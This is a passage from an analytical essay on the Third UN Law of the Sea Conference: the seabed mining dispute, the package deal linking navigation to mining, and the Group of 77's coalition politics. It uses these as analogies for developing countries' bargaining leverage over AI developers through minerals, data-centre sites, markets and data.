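The premise about lenders is also less certain than it sounds. The British, West German and Japanese governments lent money to their own companies, and a government that wants a future source of metal may tolerate more legal risk than a bank would.

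The main objection to requiring consent was that the freedom of the high seas already allowed any ship to collect nodules, just as it allowed any ship to fish. This freedom would let a company start mining without asking, but it would also let others mine the same site. A company that has surveyed one field and built equipment for it cannot move on as easily as a fishing boat can. American licences did not solve this problem because they protected the holder only against other American companies, so the United States made agreements with other mining states.

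Those agreements raise the question of whose recognition mattered, since landlocked Mali could not send a ship to take over a mine but the Soviet Union might. Broadus and Hoagland gave the example of Ocean Mining Associates, a consortium of American, Belgian and Italian companies. None of their governments had signed the Convention, so the consortium could not register its site with the commission preparing the Authority's work. The Soviet Union had signed, and could have applied for the identical area if it learned the coordinates. Industry observers thought it could get a good idea of them from satellite images of ships at work and from a claim the consortium had announced in 1974. It could then have claimed to be enforcing the Convention against an American outlaw.

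The consortia had some protection because they had traded parts of their sites with one another, so a Soviet claim would also have affected companies whose governments had signed the treaty. Broadus and Hoagland thought the most likely result of two competing systems was stalemate.

Their example narrows the second premise, because a mining company needed recognition only from the few states able to contest its site, not from most of the world. The majority still mattered indirectly, because it controlled a legal system in which a capable rival could register a claim. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the president of the conference, also threatened to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether mining outside the Convention was legal, which the General Assembly can request by vote. The opinion would not have bound the United States, but an unfavourable one could have worried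 the companies' lenders.

The conference was willing to recognize early investors' claims on certain terms. Under a resolution it adopted with the Convention, a company or state enterprise that had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining by 1983 could obtain exclusive rights to explore a site. In return, it had to propose an area large enough for two mines and let half of it go to the Enterprise or a developing country. For exploration, only one member of a consortium had to come from a country that had signed the Convention. For a mining contract after the Convention entered into force, every member's home state had to have joined. The conference therefore offered its consent partly in exchange for states joining the treaty.

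This was real leverage, but its value depended on how much anyone wanted to mine. A company that doubts it will ever open a mine will pay little for undisputed title. The majority's recognition also mattered less to the United States and West Germany, which had begun to arrange their own, than to France and Japan, which signed the treaty. Japan also cared about the majority's view because it depended on imported minerals and wanted good relations with the developing countries that supplied them.

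### What AI developers need from other states

Unlike a seabed miner, an AI developer can get secure ownership without other countries' consent. The law of the country where it trains a model protects the building, the chips and the file of parameters. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, it also has exclusive control in practice, whereas rival ships could mine the same patch of seabed. Investors have put far more money into AI than anyone put into nodules, without waiting for other governments to recognise who owns the models. The first premise of the seabed argument holds for AI, since developers want secure ownership, but the second fails because their home state can provide it.

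The nearest equivalent to refusing recognition would be refusing to protect a developer's intellectual property. A developer may want foreign courts to stop others from using leaked parameters or from training cheaper models on its model's answers. Refusing would hurt the developer only if someone in the refusing country had the chips and engineers to profit from copying. The power would therefore belong mainly to capable rivals, as it did on the seabed. Most countries have also promised in trade agreements to protect foreign intellectual property, and breaking that promise would invite retaliation.

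Developers do need other things from abroad, such as customers, minerals and sites for data centres. A country can bargain with these because it controls its own market and territory, without claiming a share in the model.

### Looking for a common heritage in AI

*Common Heritage as Public Trust* proposes managing resources beyond national jurisdiction as American law manages some shorelines and rivers, with the government as trustee for the public. Such a trust needs assets, a beneficiary, a trustee, and a way for the beneficiary to act if the trustee fails. Mankind could be the beneficiary of an AI trust as easily as of a seabed trust, and governments could create a trustee. Supplying the assets would be harder. Governments could reserve the seabed nodules for everyone in 1970 because nobody owned them, but the chips, data centres and leading models already have owners, and reserving them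 now would mean taking them away.

Training data look more promising, but governments have little to withhold. Garrido-Merchán describes the material developers use as the text and images of much of humanity, so people everywhere have contributed to the models. But developers have already copied much of what is public, and copying a text leaves the original in place. Where the law protects such material, the rights usually belong to authors and publishers rather than governments.

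A country has more control over data that are still private, such as hospital records or recordings of languages with little written material online. It can refuse to supply them, although a developer may find a substitute elsewhere. Treating such data as the common heritage of mankind could weaken the country's position, because it would have less right to withhold them or set its own price.

General human knowledge gives developing countries even less leverage because it is a global public good. Nobody can stop an AI developer from using published science, so nobody can charge for permission.

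The strongest universal claim concerns AI's effects. A dangerous system could harm people in countries that had no part in building it, so their governments have good grounds to demand a say in how developers test and release such systems. But being at risk doesn't make a country an owner. Joint owners can argue, as Jain does from Roman law and Ashanti land custom, that nobody may use the property without their agreement. A government that is only at risk can protest and seek redress after harm, but developers don't need its permission to train a model.

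Most existing projects that call themselves AI commons only pool resources that their members or funders already control. Garrido-Merchán maps them across five layers: data, computing, models, knowledge and energy. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data for the people who supplied them. The BigScience workshop trained openly licensed language models on a publicly funded supercomputer, and the European EuroHPC programme pools public computing capacity. Garrido-Merchán argues that data can be a commons even though copying never uses them up, because somebody still has to host, document and check them. That work is costly, so the users need rules about who does it.

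Garrido-Merchán acknowledges four obstacles to sharing AI models as a commons. Companies call models open while withholding what others need to rebuild them, a practice called openwashing. Shared models are of little use to people without computing power, and a few firms and states hold most of it. Members may use what others maintain without contributing anything. A commons may also become harder to sustain as it grows.

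Even a successful AI commons would not give developing countries the kind of claim that the common heritage principle gave them. That principle counts everyone as an owner, including people who contributed nothing, so it supported a claim against companies that had the technology. Ostrom's lasting commons had clear boundaries, and the members decided who was inside. An AI commons would likewise give its members a claim on what they had pooled, but none on the models of a company that stayed outside. It may still help them bargain, since a country with shared computers and a usable open model loses less by refusing a poor offer.

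Some of the infrastructure for AI lies beyond national territory, but the law there mostly follows the freedom of the high seas. Any state may lay a data cable across the deep seabed without other states' permission. If companies one day put large data centres in orbit, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty will bar states from claiming sovereignty over orbit but leave them free to use it. The 1979 Moon Agreement applies the common heritage principle to the Moon and its resources, but only eighteen states have ratified it, and none of them has a significant space programme of its own.

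## Linking one issue to another

Developing countries had little power to stop a determined company from mining, but they could withhold something the industrial states' navies wanted. Negotiators call this issue linkage. A party that is weak on one issue withholds agreement on another, where it is stronger, until it gets better terms on the first. This works only if the other side cannot get what it wants on the second issue in some other way.

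### The package deal

The United Nations' 1958 conference on the law of the sea divided the subject among four separate conventions. Governments could not agree there, or at another conference in 1960, on the width of the territorial sea, the belt of coastal water over which a state has sovereignty. The General Assembly decided that governments at the next conference, which opened in 1973, should consider the problems of the oceans as a whole.

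Delegates called the result a package deal, meaning one treaty in which each state accepted some terms it disliked in exchange for others it wanted. Álvaro de Soto, who had confronted Kissinger in 1976, said at a symposium two months before the final vote that states could not pick and choose parts of the treaty (Buderi and Caron, 1985, *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea*).

Three main committees shared the work, and the two sides wanted different things from each:

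| Committee | Subject | What many developing countries wanted | What the maritime powers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Mining in the Area | International control, a share of the income, protection for countries mining the same metals on land | Secure access for their companies |
| II | Territorial seas, straits and coastal zones | Rights over fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles | Free passage for ships, submarines and aircraft |
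| III | Pollution and marine research | A right to refuse foreign research off their coasts | Freedom for research ships |

The Group of 77 had the votes to adopt almost any text, but a "gentleman's agreement" attached to the conference's rules of procedure limited when states could vote (United Nations, 2014). Delegations would make every effort to reach consensus, and would not vote on matters of substance until those efforts had failed. Before any such vote, the conference had to decide that agreement was out of reach, which required two-thirds of the states voting, including a majority of all those taking part in the session.

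The Group of 77 gave up little by accepting this rule, because a text passed over the objections of the mining countries would not have bound those countries. In return, every state had a reason to keep negotiating on all the subjects until the end.

The conference also had no draft to start from. In 1975 it asked the chairman of each committee to write a single text, and the chairmen were free to choose among the proposals or draft their own. Delegations then found these texts hard to change. From 1977 the conference's officers would revise the combined draft only if a change had widespread and substantial support. Whoever controlled the first draft therefore had a good deal of influence, and on the seabed that was the Group of 77. According to *Results of the Third Law of the Sea Conference 1974 to 1976* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of the US Congress's audit office, the 1975 seabed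 text gave the new Authority complete control over mining, as the Group wanted.

The last part of the package was a ban on reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from some terms of a treaty it joins. The Convention allows them only where an article expressly permits them. When some governments tried to loosen this rule in 1982, one delegate objected that reservations would "completely shatter" the draft and the package deal behind it, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. A state could not join for the navigation rules and opt out of the mining rules, but the ban did not prevent it from staying out of the Convention and following the navigation rules anyway.

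### Passage through straits

By the early 1970s many governments wanted to widen the territorial sea to 12 nautical miles. Where two shores are less than 24 miles apart, this would leave no high seas between them. Staats reported that it would affect more than 100 straits. Foreign ships would still have had a right of innocent passage, but this right did not cover aircraft, and submarines had to travel on the surface. Some coastal governments had also claimed the right to turn ships away because of their type, cargo or destination.

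The United States therefore would agree to 12 miles only if the treaty also created a right of transit passage. This right would let ships and aircraft cross a strait without delay in their "normal mode", which for a submarine means underwater. Bruce Harlow, an admiral and lawyer in the US Navy, defended that reading at the 1982 symposium against scholars who thought the text unclear.

The United States also feared that coastal states would gradually turn a 200-mile resource zone into a territorial sea. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman, told the symposium that disagreement over the limits of the territorial sea had nearly led to war four times in his lifetime, most recently when American forces shot down two Libyan aircraft the year before.

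In exchange, the maritime powers mainly offered to recognize wider coastal zones. Platzoeder (1974) reported during the talks that the two superpowers saw their chief concession as accepting economic zones of up to 188 miles beyond a 12-mile territorial sea. In return, the Soviet Union and its allies asked for free passage through straits, freedom of navigation and a seabed regime, among other things, and the United States wanted a similar bargain. An American plan in the CIA's *July-August 1973 Preparatory Meeting for the Law of the Sea Conference* recommended building a broad front on straits and holding private talks with moderate coastal developing countries about a package covering all American interests.

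This exchange took place almost entirely inside Committee II. According to Harlow, the maritime powers obtained transit passage by accepting wider territorial seas and 200-mile resource rights, as part of a package on that committee's subjects. On his account, those concessions were enough to secure passage without any on the seabed. Developing countries linked the seabed to this exchange through the rule that no part of the treaty was final until all of it was.

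### How strong the link was

During the 1970s the link seems to have worked, at least in part. Staats reported that delegations had virtually resolved the territorial sea and straits issues at the 1975 session. If the United States could have kept those gains whatever happened next, it would have had less reason to make concessions on the seabed. Yet in 1976 Kissinger offered to help the Enterprise. According to the State Department record, he had told his delegation that a world without a treaty would be "chaotic" and would undermine freedom of navigation. The administration also opposed the mining bills in Congress because it thought acting alone would endanger the whole treaty, including the navigation articles.

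The United States made its offers partly because of navigation and partly because mining companies wanted secure title. Each side also put pressure on the other. The revised seabed text of spring 1976 included many American proposals, and the Group of 77 complained that it guaranteed companies too much.

The link weakened when American priorities changed. McCloskey estimated that security and settled maritime boundaries had once accounted for 80 per cent of the American interest in the treaty, and the seabed for 20 per cent. He said these proportions had reversed when Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, but had begun to shift again by the time of the symposium. These were a politician's impressions, but they fit the navy's behaviour. The military had more to lose from a failed treaty than any other part of the government, yet it had stopped pressing for compromise on mining, and Harlow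 warned foreign governments that it would not be the "weak flank" in the effort to change the seabed articles.

A legal problem was probably more damaging. Customary law, which grows out of what governments do and accept as obligatory, can bind states that never sign a treaty on the subject. Jonathan Charney, an American law professor, argued at the symposium that the conference had sped up the formation of customary law by letting governments discover what they all accepted. He expected the 12-mile territorial sea, transit passage and 200-mile zones to shape general international law even if the Convention never entered into force. He thought seabed mining was different because it needed detailed written rules and often a new institution to apply them.

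Developing countries had tied a benefit the United States might get without the treaty to one they themselves could get only through it.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether the United States can get the navigation rules without joining the treaty. Suppose the rules are worth 80 to the United States and the seabed terms are a loss of 30. If staying out means losing the navigation rules entirely, joining leaves it better off by 50. But if customary law gives it three-quarters of their value anyway, it already has 60. Joining then adds only 20 in navigation benefits and still brings the loss of 30, so it stays out. To get it to join, the developing countries would have to reduce that loss to below 20.

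### The 1983 ocean policy

After the conference adopted the Convention over American objections, officials had to decide what to do about navigation. In *Report to the President on Law of the Sea*, Bremer sent on a paper in June 1982 on how the United States should now pursue its interests in navigation and seabed mining. Reagan announced in July that he would not sign the Convention, because of its mining provisions.

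Reagan gave his answer on navigation in a statement on 10 March 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983). The United States would follow the Convention's balance of interests on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation and overflight. It would recognise other states' rights off their coasts, as the Convention described them, as long as those states respected American rights there. It also claimed a 200-mile economic zone. Reagan added that seabed mining remained a freedom open to all nations.

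With the condition about respecting American rights, the United States again offered coastal states the bargain from Committee II, but outside the treaty. It would recognise the 200-mile zone of a developing country with a long coast if that country let American ships pass. The country could get this without American agreement on the seabed, so it had less reason to hold out for better mining terms. The confidential version of the policy, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 83*, also gave priority to a seabed arrangement outside the Convention and to persuading allies not to accept the Convention's own.

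The claim that the United States had obtained navigation rights for nothing was disputed. Elliot Richardson, who led the American delegation from 1977 to 1980, insisted that the country could not claim the treaty's rights for its warships without signing. At the symposium, Bernardo Zuleta, the UN official responsible for the conference, pointed out that there was little agreement in practice. He had found at least ten versions of extended coastal jurisdiction around the Caribbean, and only ten of 24 countries had modelled their laws on parts of the draft. South Korea said it would support the treaty but require notice or permission before foreign warships entered its territorial sea, and China took the same position.

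The American approach of staying outside the Convention held up fairly well over the following decades. In *Peace at Sea*, Koh (2016), who had presided over the conference and had no reason to favour the American decision, wrote that the United States recognises the Convention as customary law, seeks to conform to it and expects others to do the same. *Accession to the U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American institute that opposes joining, argues that the country has protected its rights for centuries without such a treaty and describes a Freedom of Navigation Program through which the government defends them. A country without a large navy could not rely on customary law in the same way.

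In return for passage rights, the United States accepted the wider zones that coastal states wanted, but it conceded much less on the seabed. Linking the two issues brought offers from Kissinger while his government thought it needed a treaty, but lost most of its effect once a later administration decided that it did not.

### Whether to negotiate everything at once

Edward Miles, a political scientist who had observed the sessions, called the design of the conference "a major error" in *The Structure and Effects of the Decision Process in the Seabed Committee* (1977). He thought that trying to settle the entire law of the sea at once had made official failure highly probable. Delegates had put off the hard decisions in 1974 and 1975, so the problems piled up. For example, the chairman of Committee II had prepared a single text at the 1974 session, but others persuaded him not to introduce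 it. According to Miles, the text that appeared a year later was reportedly not very different.

Miles also argued that coastal states had taken control of the Group of 77. The draft met their interests but not those of landlocked countries, states that fished far from home, or maritime states that wanted freedom to do research. He expected that several of these governments would not sign soon and thought a universal solution was unlikely.

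He was wrong about the outcome, since the conference produced a treaty that had 166 parties by 2014, counting the European Union. He was more accurate in predicting difficulties over signature, though the most important refusal concerned the mining rules.

Smaller negotiations might well have been quicker, which might have been better for developing countries if they had signed before the American government changed. But a treaty on navigation alone would have given the maritime powers what they most wanted, leaving the landlocked members of the Group with nothing to withhold when negotiations turned to the seabed. The earlier attempt at separate conventions had not been a success either. The more useful lesson from Miles is that a package keeps a weak issue attached to a strong one only while the strong one is unsettled, and eight years of discussion gave governments time to settle the navigation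 rules in practice.

### What developing countries control in AI

Governments are not negotiating a comparable package for AI. They meet in separate forums, and a state can join one and ignore another. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs, lists several created in 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that makes wider access to computing power an objective. In July, 29 countries founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, and the United States stayed away. According to the article, none of this has added "a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

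Without a package, developing countries have to link AI terms to things they control outside the negotiation.

Data centres need copper for wiring and batteries for backup power, and chip factories use small amounts of many rarer metals. Chip makers and data centre builders depend on whoever mines and refines these critical minerals. How much a producer can demand depends mainly on how many other producers there are.

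American officials at the symposium worried that mineral exporters would form a cartel, as oil producers had. De Soto replied that he had spent years trying to set one up for copper and that it could not be done, because developed countries produced too many of these metals themselves and the world needed the metals less than oil.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025, then replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled over the year. The Congolese government wanted a better price and got it, but it did not ask for chips or AI services in return for cobalt. Export limits also encourage buyers to look elsewhere. If nodule mining starts in the Pacific under American law, it will weaken the leverage of countries that export the same metals from land.

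China has made the clearest use of minerals to change rules on technology. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that it refines for most of the world. Within weeks it agreed with the United States to suspend the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The case shows that minerals can be used to change chip policy when one country dominates the supply. But China is also a leading state in AI, and no other developing country controls an equally essential input.

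**Sites and power for data centres.** AI companies need land, electricity and permission to build, and a government with spare power can offer all three. The United States and China host about 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to SAIIA, while Africa hosts about 1 per cent. Most developing countries are therefore trying to attract an industry that can build elsewhere.

The United Arab Emirates has gained the most from linking issues. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the US Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and to a Saudi company. The country had energy, land and a great deal of money to invest, and could help American companies expand faster than they could at home. It still depended on American licences for the chips.

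Kenya had much less to offer. SAIIA reports that Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because the project would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. Kenya did not have the electricity, and there is no sign that it was bargaining. A developer that cannot get enough power in one country can build in another.

A host government's bargaining position probably improves once a data center is built, since the owner cannot move the building or the power lines. The government could then ask for more tax, or for computing time for local universities. It would have less leverage than with a mine, because the chips lose value within a few years. If it pushed too hard, the owner might not replace them, or the owner's home government might block the replacements.

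**Markets and users.** AI developers need customers and compete for them. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that the value of AI depends on the value people create by using it. More than a billion young people will enter the workforce in developing countries over the next decade, and American and Chinese companies both want them to grow up using their products.

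Competition between suppliers helps even fairly small countries. SAIIA reports that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. Both governments had a usable alternative to an American supplier. But as SAIIA notes, switching models does not change who makes the chips they run on, and Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems.

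Threatening to close a market is harder, because other governments can use linkage too. India has the most potential users in the Group of 77 and for years charged foreign companies a 6 per cent levy on online advertising. It abolished the levy in April 2025 while seeking a trade deal with the United States. American technology companies wanted access to India's users, but Indian exporters needed the American market. A smaller country would have even less leverage, since losing its customers would hardly affect a developer.

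**Data and data workers.** Danish names data and young populations as the other main AI assets of developing countries. A government can refuse access to private data such as health records, but not to text that is already public.

Recent disputes over health aid show what can happen when a developing country resists sharing its data. In December 2025 Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States that included data sharing, and the Kenyan High Court suspended that part about a week later. In February 2026 Zimbabwe broke off talks on a similar agreement, objecting that it would have to hand over data and biological samples without any guarantee of access to the medicines that might result. It kept its data but gave up the American money on offer. These agreements were about disease rather than AI, but a country asked for medical data to train an AI model would face much the same problem.

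Governments have less control over data workers, the people who label images, rate answers and write examples for training. Much of this work goes to poorer countries because wages there are low. A contractor can move it to another country without moving any machinery, and AI systems can now do some of it themselves. If one government alone demands higher pay, it risks losing the jobs to its neighbours. If several governments set the same minimum pay, they would lose fewer jobs, though each would still be tempted to undercut the rest. Danish warns that without better policies, developing countries could remain a source of data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere.

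Every developing country has votes in international bodies, even if it has no minerals or spare electricity. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members over American opposition. The panel can publish findings, but the United States does not need anything from it, so losing the vote did the country little harm.

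Votes give developing countries more leverage when they decide something that leading states want. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which benefits companies that sell software and online services. Each renewal of the agreement has required consensus, so one government could hold it up and ask for something in return. Exporting countries can respond as Reagan did in 1983 and pursue what they want outside the multilateral forum, in this case by getting the same commitment through bilateral trade agreements.

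The best recent example of linkage in an international body is the pandemic agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. It is based partly on a trade in which countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies would aim to make a fifth of their vaccines and medicines available to the World Health Organization in an emergency, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to a later annex, and the United States, which was leaving the organisation, did not take part. Developing countries got this far because they could combine their votes with samples that drug companies need from wherever the next outbreak starts. AI developers do not need anything as urgently from as many countries.

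### A few states or the whole bloc

Minerals and data-centre sites give a handful of countries real leverage. Every country in the Group of 77 has a vote, but the leading AI states can usually do without those votes. Markets and data fall in between. India has enough users to matter on its own, but most governments would have to act together to get a developer to change its terms.

The seabed conference had a similar imbalance, because only some developing countries controlled important straits. Indonesia and Malaysia, which border the Strait of Malacca, had declared in 1971 that it was not an international strait. Most of Africa's landlocked countries had no comparable leverage. The package deal let them share the strait states' leverage by tying passage through Malacca to a text that also covered the seabed. The strait states had reason to accept this because they wanted other developing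 countries' votes for their own coastal claims.

Governments could try to build something similar for AI. SAIIA thinks the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, regulate AI too differently to agree on common rules, but could bargain collectively for chips. It suggests that the group's New Development Bank pay for shared computing capacity. Other countries in the region already use a state-owned computing centre in South Africa. A country rich in minerals or energy could also ask a developer to reserve some computing time for its neighbours as a condition of doing business.

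It is less clear why the Emirates would ask. Strait states in the 1970s needed their neighbours' votes to get their coastal claims into the treaty. The Emirates needs a licence from Washington to import chips, but it does not need anyone's vote.

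## Holding a coalition together

Landlocked states could share the strait states' leverage only because both negotiated as one bloc. For more than a decade, the Group of 77 kept over a hundred governments behind a common position on seabed mining, although some feared mining, a few hoped to profit from it, and most had little at stake.

### Inside the Group of 77

*The Group of 77 at the United Nations* (Friedman and Williams, 1979) uses accounts from participants and observers to describe the Group's private meetings, about which scholars had published little at the time. It gives an American view, since Friedman had served on the American delegation as a congressional staff representative and was working for the Defense Department when the article appeared.

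The Group had Latin American, African and Asian regional groups, but also a caucus of all members and a coordinator for each committee. De Soto of Peru was the coordinator on the seabed. Friedman and Williams describe an imaginary but typical caucus on who should be allowed to mine, held in the two hours before a full session of the conference. Algeria wants the Authority to be the only operator. Tanzania, Libya and Tunisia agree, and accuse other members of selling out to the United States. Singapore replies that without private companies nobody will mine. During a recess both camps lobby undecided delegations such as Chad and Madagascar. With five minutes left, the coordinator proposes letting both the Authority and companies mine, and nearly everyone votes for it.

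Friedman and Williams thought the Group's 114 members included 20 to 30 moderate leaders and 6 to 10 radical ones. In their account, only a few countries cared about the result and the rest deferred to the moderates.

Miles, whom they quote, saw the same indifference help Algeria's camp at the 1975 session. He wrote that for most delegations the seabed was "an expendable issue in substantive terms", and that many had come without formal instructions. They did not expect much money from it, because they assumed that the Authority's running costs and compensation for metal exporters would use up almost all the revenue. Algeria, with help from Tanzania and Mauritania, tied the seabed to the campaign for a New International Economic Order, a programme for changing the terms of world trade and finance in favour of poorer countries. Members with no stake in mining joined in, and the moderates mostly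 kept quiet for fear of being called tools of Western imperialism.

A government that expects to gain nothing from an issue can trade its vote, often for support on an issue it does care about. This is called log-rolling. For example, a copper exporter that wants compensation for lost sales and a coastal state that wants a 200-mile territorial sea might agree to support each other's demands in the caucus. Friedman and Williams then add a naval power that secretly offers to back compensation if the copper exporter stops pushing for the territorial sea. The exporter takes the better offer. Outsiders could therefore divide the Group with the same kind of trade that held it together.

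Western hostility helped hold the coalition together. At the trade conference of 1964, the Group's radicals disliked its draft on new institutions, but every member defended the draft once it was public. Friedman and Williams thought a common enemy united developing countries more than anything else did. Richard Darman, a former deputy head of the American delegation, concluded that the United States should stop treating the South as a single bloc, because the South's interests and cultures were too varied for it to hold together without that treatment.

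The Group also held important offices. A Sri Lankan presided over the conference, a Cameroonian chaired the seabed committee, and a Venezuelan chaired the committee on coastal zones. A Bulgarian chaired the committee on pollution and research, so Western states held none of these four posts.

### Metal exporters and landlocked states

Brazil, Chile, Gabon, Peru, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and Zambia mined metals found in the nodules. They lobbied inside the Group for limits on seabed production, agreements to support metal prices, and compensation for lost export earnings. Most other members imported these metals, or goods made from them, and would have gained from lower prices.

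The exporters largely got the Group's support because they cared far more than the importers did. A fall in the copper price would have saved an importing country a little on many purchases, but it could have wrecked Zambia's public finances. The exporters kept pressing for guarantees until late in the conference. A United Nations report from the seabed talks records the Group asking for at least two seats for developing land-based producers on the Economic Planning Commission, which was to advise the Authority on how seabed mining would affect metal markets.

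Landlocked states wanted a secure right to reach the sea through their neighbours, a share of the fish in their neighbours' zones, and income from the Area. According to a United Nations record, their delegates argued at the conference that an earlier treaty had proclaimed free access to the sea without adequate means of making it effective. Landlocked states formed a bloc with states that had short coastlines or narrow continental shelves. It had more than 50 members, including both Austria and Chad, which was enough to block a two-thirds majority in a conference of about 150 states.

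The bloc never used that power to bring the conference down, and Friedman and Williams thought it unlikely to. It had good reason for caution, because a landlocked country sends its exports through a neighbour's ports and quarrelling with that neighbour is risky. The United States quietly supported several of the landlocked states' demands, and some of them saw a possible trade in which they would support American aims on the seabed. But the Area was also the one part of the ocean where Chad would have the same rights as Brazil, which gave the landlocked states a reason to stay with the Group on mining.

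### What the 200-mile zones cost

The coastal members' claims were older than the Group. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf. Chile, Ecuador and Peru responded with claims that reached 200 miles out to sea, and by 1970 nine Latin American states were defending such claims together. Lowe (1976) reports in *The International Seabed and the Single Negotiating Text* that from 1968 the Latin American delegations voted with other developing countries for a strong international regime but took care to protect their own wide claims. A few developing countries with offshore oil or large claims sided with the industrial states that wanted to go slowly.

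The zones were worth far more to some members than to others. A small inhabited island far from other land can claim a circle of sea 200 nautical miles in radius, about 430,000 square kilometres, while landlocked Chad can claim nothing. Every extension of national rights also left less for the Area, in which all members were supposed to have an equal interest.

Coastal members shared little of what they gained. Venezuela refused to let neighbouring Caribbean islands catch its surplus fish. The Convention eventually gave landlocked states a right of transit to the sea and some claim on surplus fish in their region, on terms they had to negotiate with their neighbours. Friedman and Williams concluded that richer members of the Group repeatedly prospered at the expense of poorer ones.

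This also weakened the Group's unity on mining, because coastal members could have their zones without a seabed deal, while landlocked members were still waiting for their share.

The coalition first split publicly in 1978, over the conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe, who had lost his accreditation after a change in Sri Lankan politics. The Latin American group challenged his right to continue, partly to gain power for its own candidate and partly because some coastal states thought he favoured landlocked ones. African, Arab and Asian members voted to keep him, and won.

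The Group more often avoided splits by combining its members' demands. Radicals got a powerful Authority, metal exporters got limits on production and a promise of compensation, and every member could hope for a share of the income. Each demand won support inside the bloc, and most of the burden would fall on the mining countries. By 1979 the Group was "broadly satisfied" with the seabed text, according to a United Nations conference document, though alarmed that some industrial states were threatening to pass their own mining laws. The demands that held the Group together probably contributed to those threats, because each one made staying outside the treaty more attractive to the states able to mine.

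### Engo, small groups and the radicals

The 150 delegations were too many to draft a treaty together, so most of the bargaining on mining took place in smaller groups. These groups helped only if the larger blocs accepted their results. In 1977 the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen led informal talks that produced a compromise on mining. Paul Bamela Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, then changed the draft in the Group of 77's favour before it went into the official text. Elliot Richardson, the chief American negotiator, called the result unacceptable and objected that Engo had produced it in private.

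The next year, the conference set up three negotiating groups on the seabed, chaired by Frank Njenga of Kenya, Tommy Koh of Singapore and Engo. Later, a working group of 21 delegations, chosen to represent the main interests, took over much of the work. Putting developing-country diplomats in charge made compromises easier to defend in the Group's caucus.

Friedman and Williams call Engo an activist whose behaviour was "sometimes unpredictable". Ranganathan puts him at the centre of a different history in *The seabed and the South* (2023). Ranganathan argues that the "stock story" of how the seabed became the common heritage of mankind sorts diplomats from developing countries into "extremists" and "moderates", and so leaves out the radical alternatives that some of them proposed and tried to write into law. The paper presents these diplomats as legal thinkers with their own plans for the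 world economy, and ties their work on the sea to the wider struggle against colonial rule.

Friedman and Williams define a moderate as a government willing to negotiate and compromise instead of engaging in "ideological posturing". In their caucus scene, the moderates' proposal is close to the American one. A country therefore counts as moderate partly because its position is close to that of the United States, and a reader could easily miss that Algeria had a definite proposal for who should mine the seabed.

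In 1971 thirteen Latin American countries suggested that the Authority should mine through its own company, with private firms taking part only as contractors or partners. Five years later Kissinger offered to help finance that company, the Enterprise, alongside private mines. Mining by the Authority, which industrial states had regarded as extreme, became half of the final system. Supporters of the 1971 proposal did not get the monopoly they wanted, but without their demand the Americans would have had little reason to offer anything for the Enterprise.

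The radicals also made the Group's refusals more believable. Miles thought some of them hardly cared whether the talks failed and the rich countries mined alone, because that would support their case against the existing economic order. A member that can live with failure makes a bloc's threat to walk out credible, but it also makes agreement harder for members that want one. Ranganathan's history shows that the radicals did more than get in the way. The difficulty remains that many members, by Miles's account, had no strong view about the plans made in their name.

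### The coalition for a pause on mining

Today's most active seabed coalition supports a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban on mining, mainly because scientists know too little about the damage that mining would do to life on the ocean floor. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, launched an alliance for a moratorium at a UN ocean conference in 2022, according to Net Zero News' *Austria is 32nd country to advocate for pause, moratorium or ban*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations discuss deep seabed mining in international waters amid growing concerns* (2024) lists five more states that joined the coalition around the Authority's meetings in the summer of 2024: Austria, Guatemala, Honduras, Tuvalu and Malta, whose ambassador had proposed the common heritage in 1967. allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025) put the total at 38 states a year later.

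The coalition had 43 members just before the Authority's Assembly met in July 2026, according to *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again* (Hutchins, 2026). James Michel, a former president of Seychelles, counted 45 on 3 August in *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean*. The more complete figure is probably the 46 in Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026), which adds Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo.

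Unlike the Group of 77, this coalition includes both rich and developing countries, among them France, Britain, Mexico, Brazil and seven Pacific states. Many developing countries have not joined, and some governments in both groups want mining to begin. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty provision to press the Authority to finish its rules within two years. Michel points out that Seychelles bans mining in its own waters but has not joined the call for an international pause. He urges the African Union and other regional bodies to adopt common positions so that small states do not face mining companies alone.

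The July 2026 session ended without mining rules. Delegates made progress on some subjects, such as identifying who really controls a mining company, but still disagreed about environmental safeguards, inspections, liability and benefit sharing. They had not even settled whether the rules would cover only nodules or other deposits too. The Council asked for written proposals by 1 October, decided against an extra meeting that month and postponed further negotiation until March 2027, according to Michel and Mongabay.

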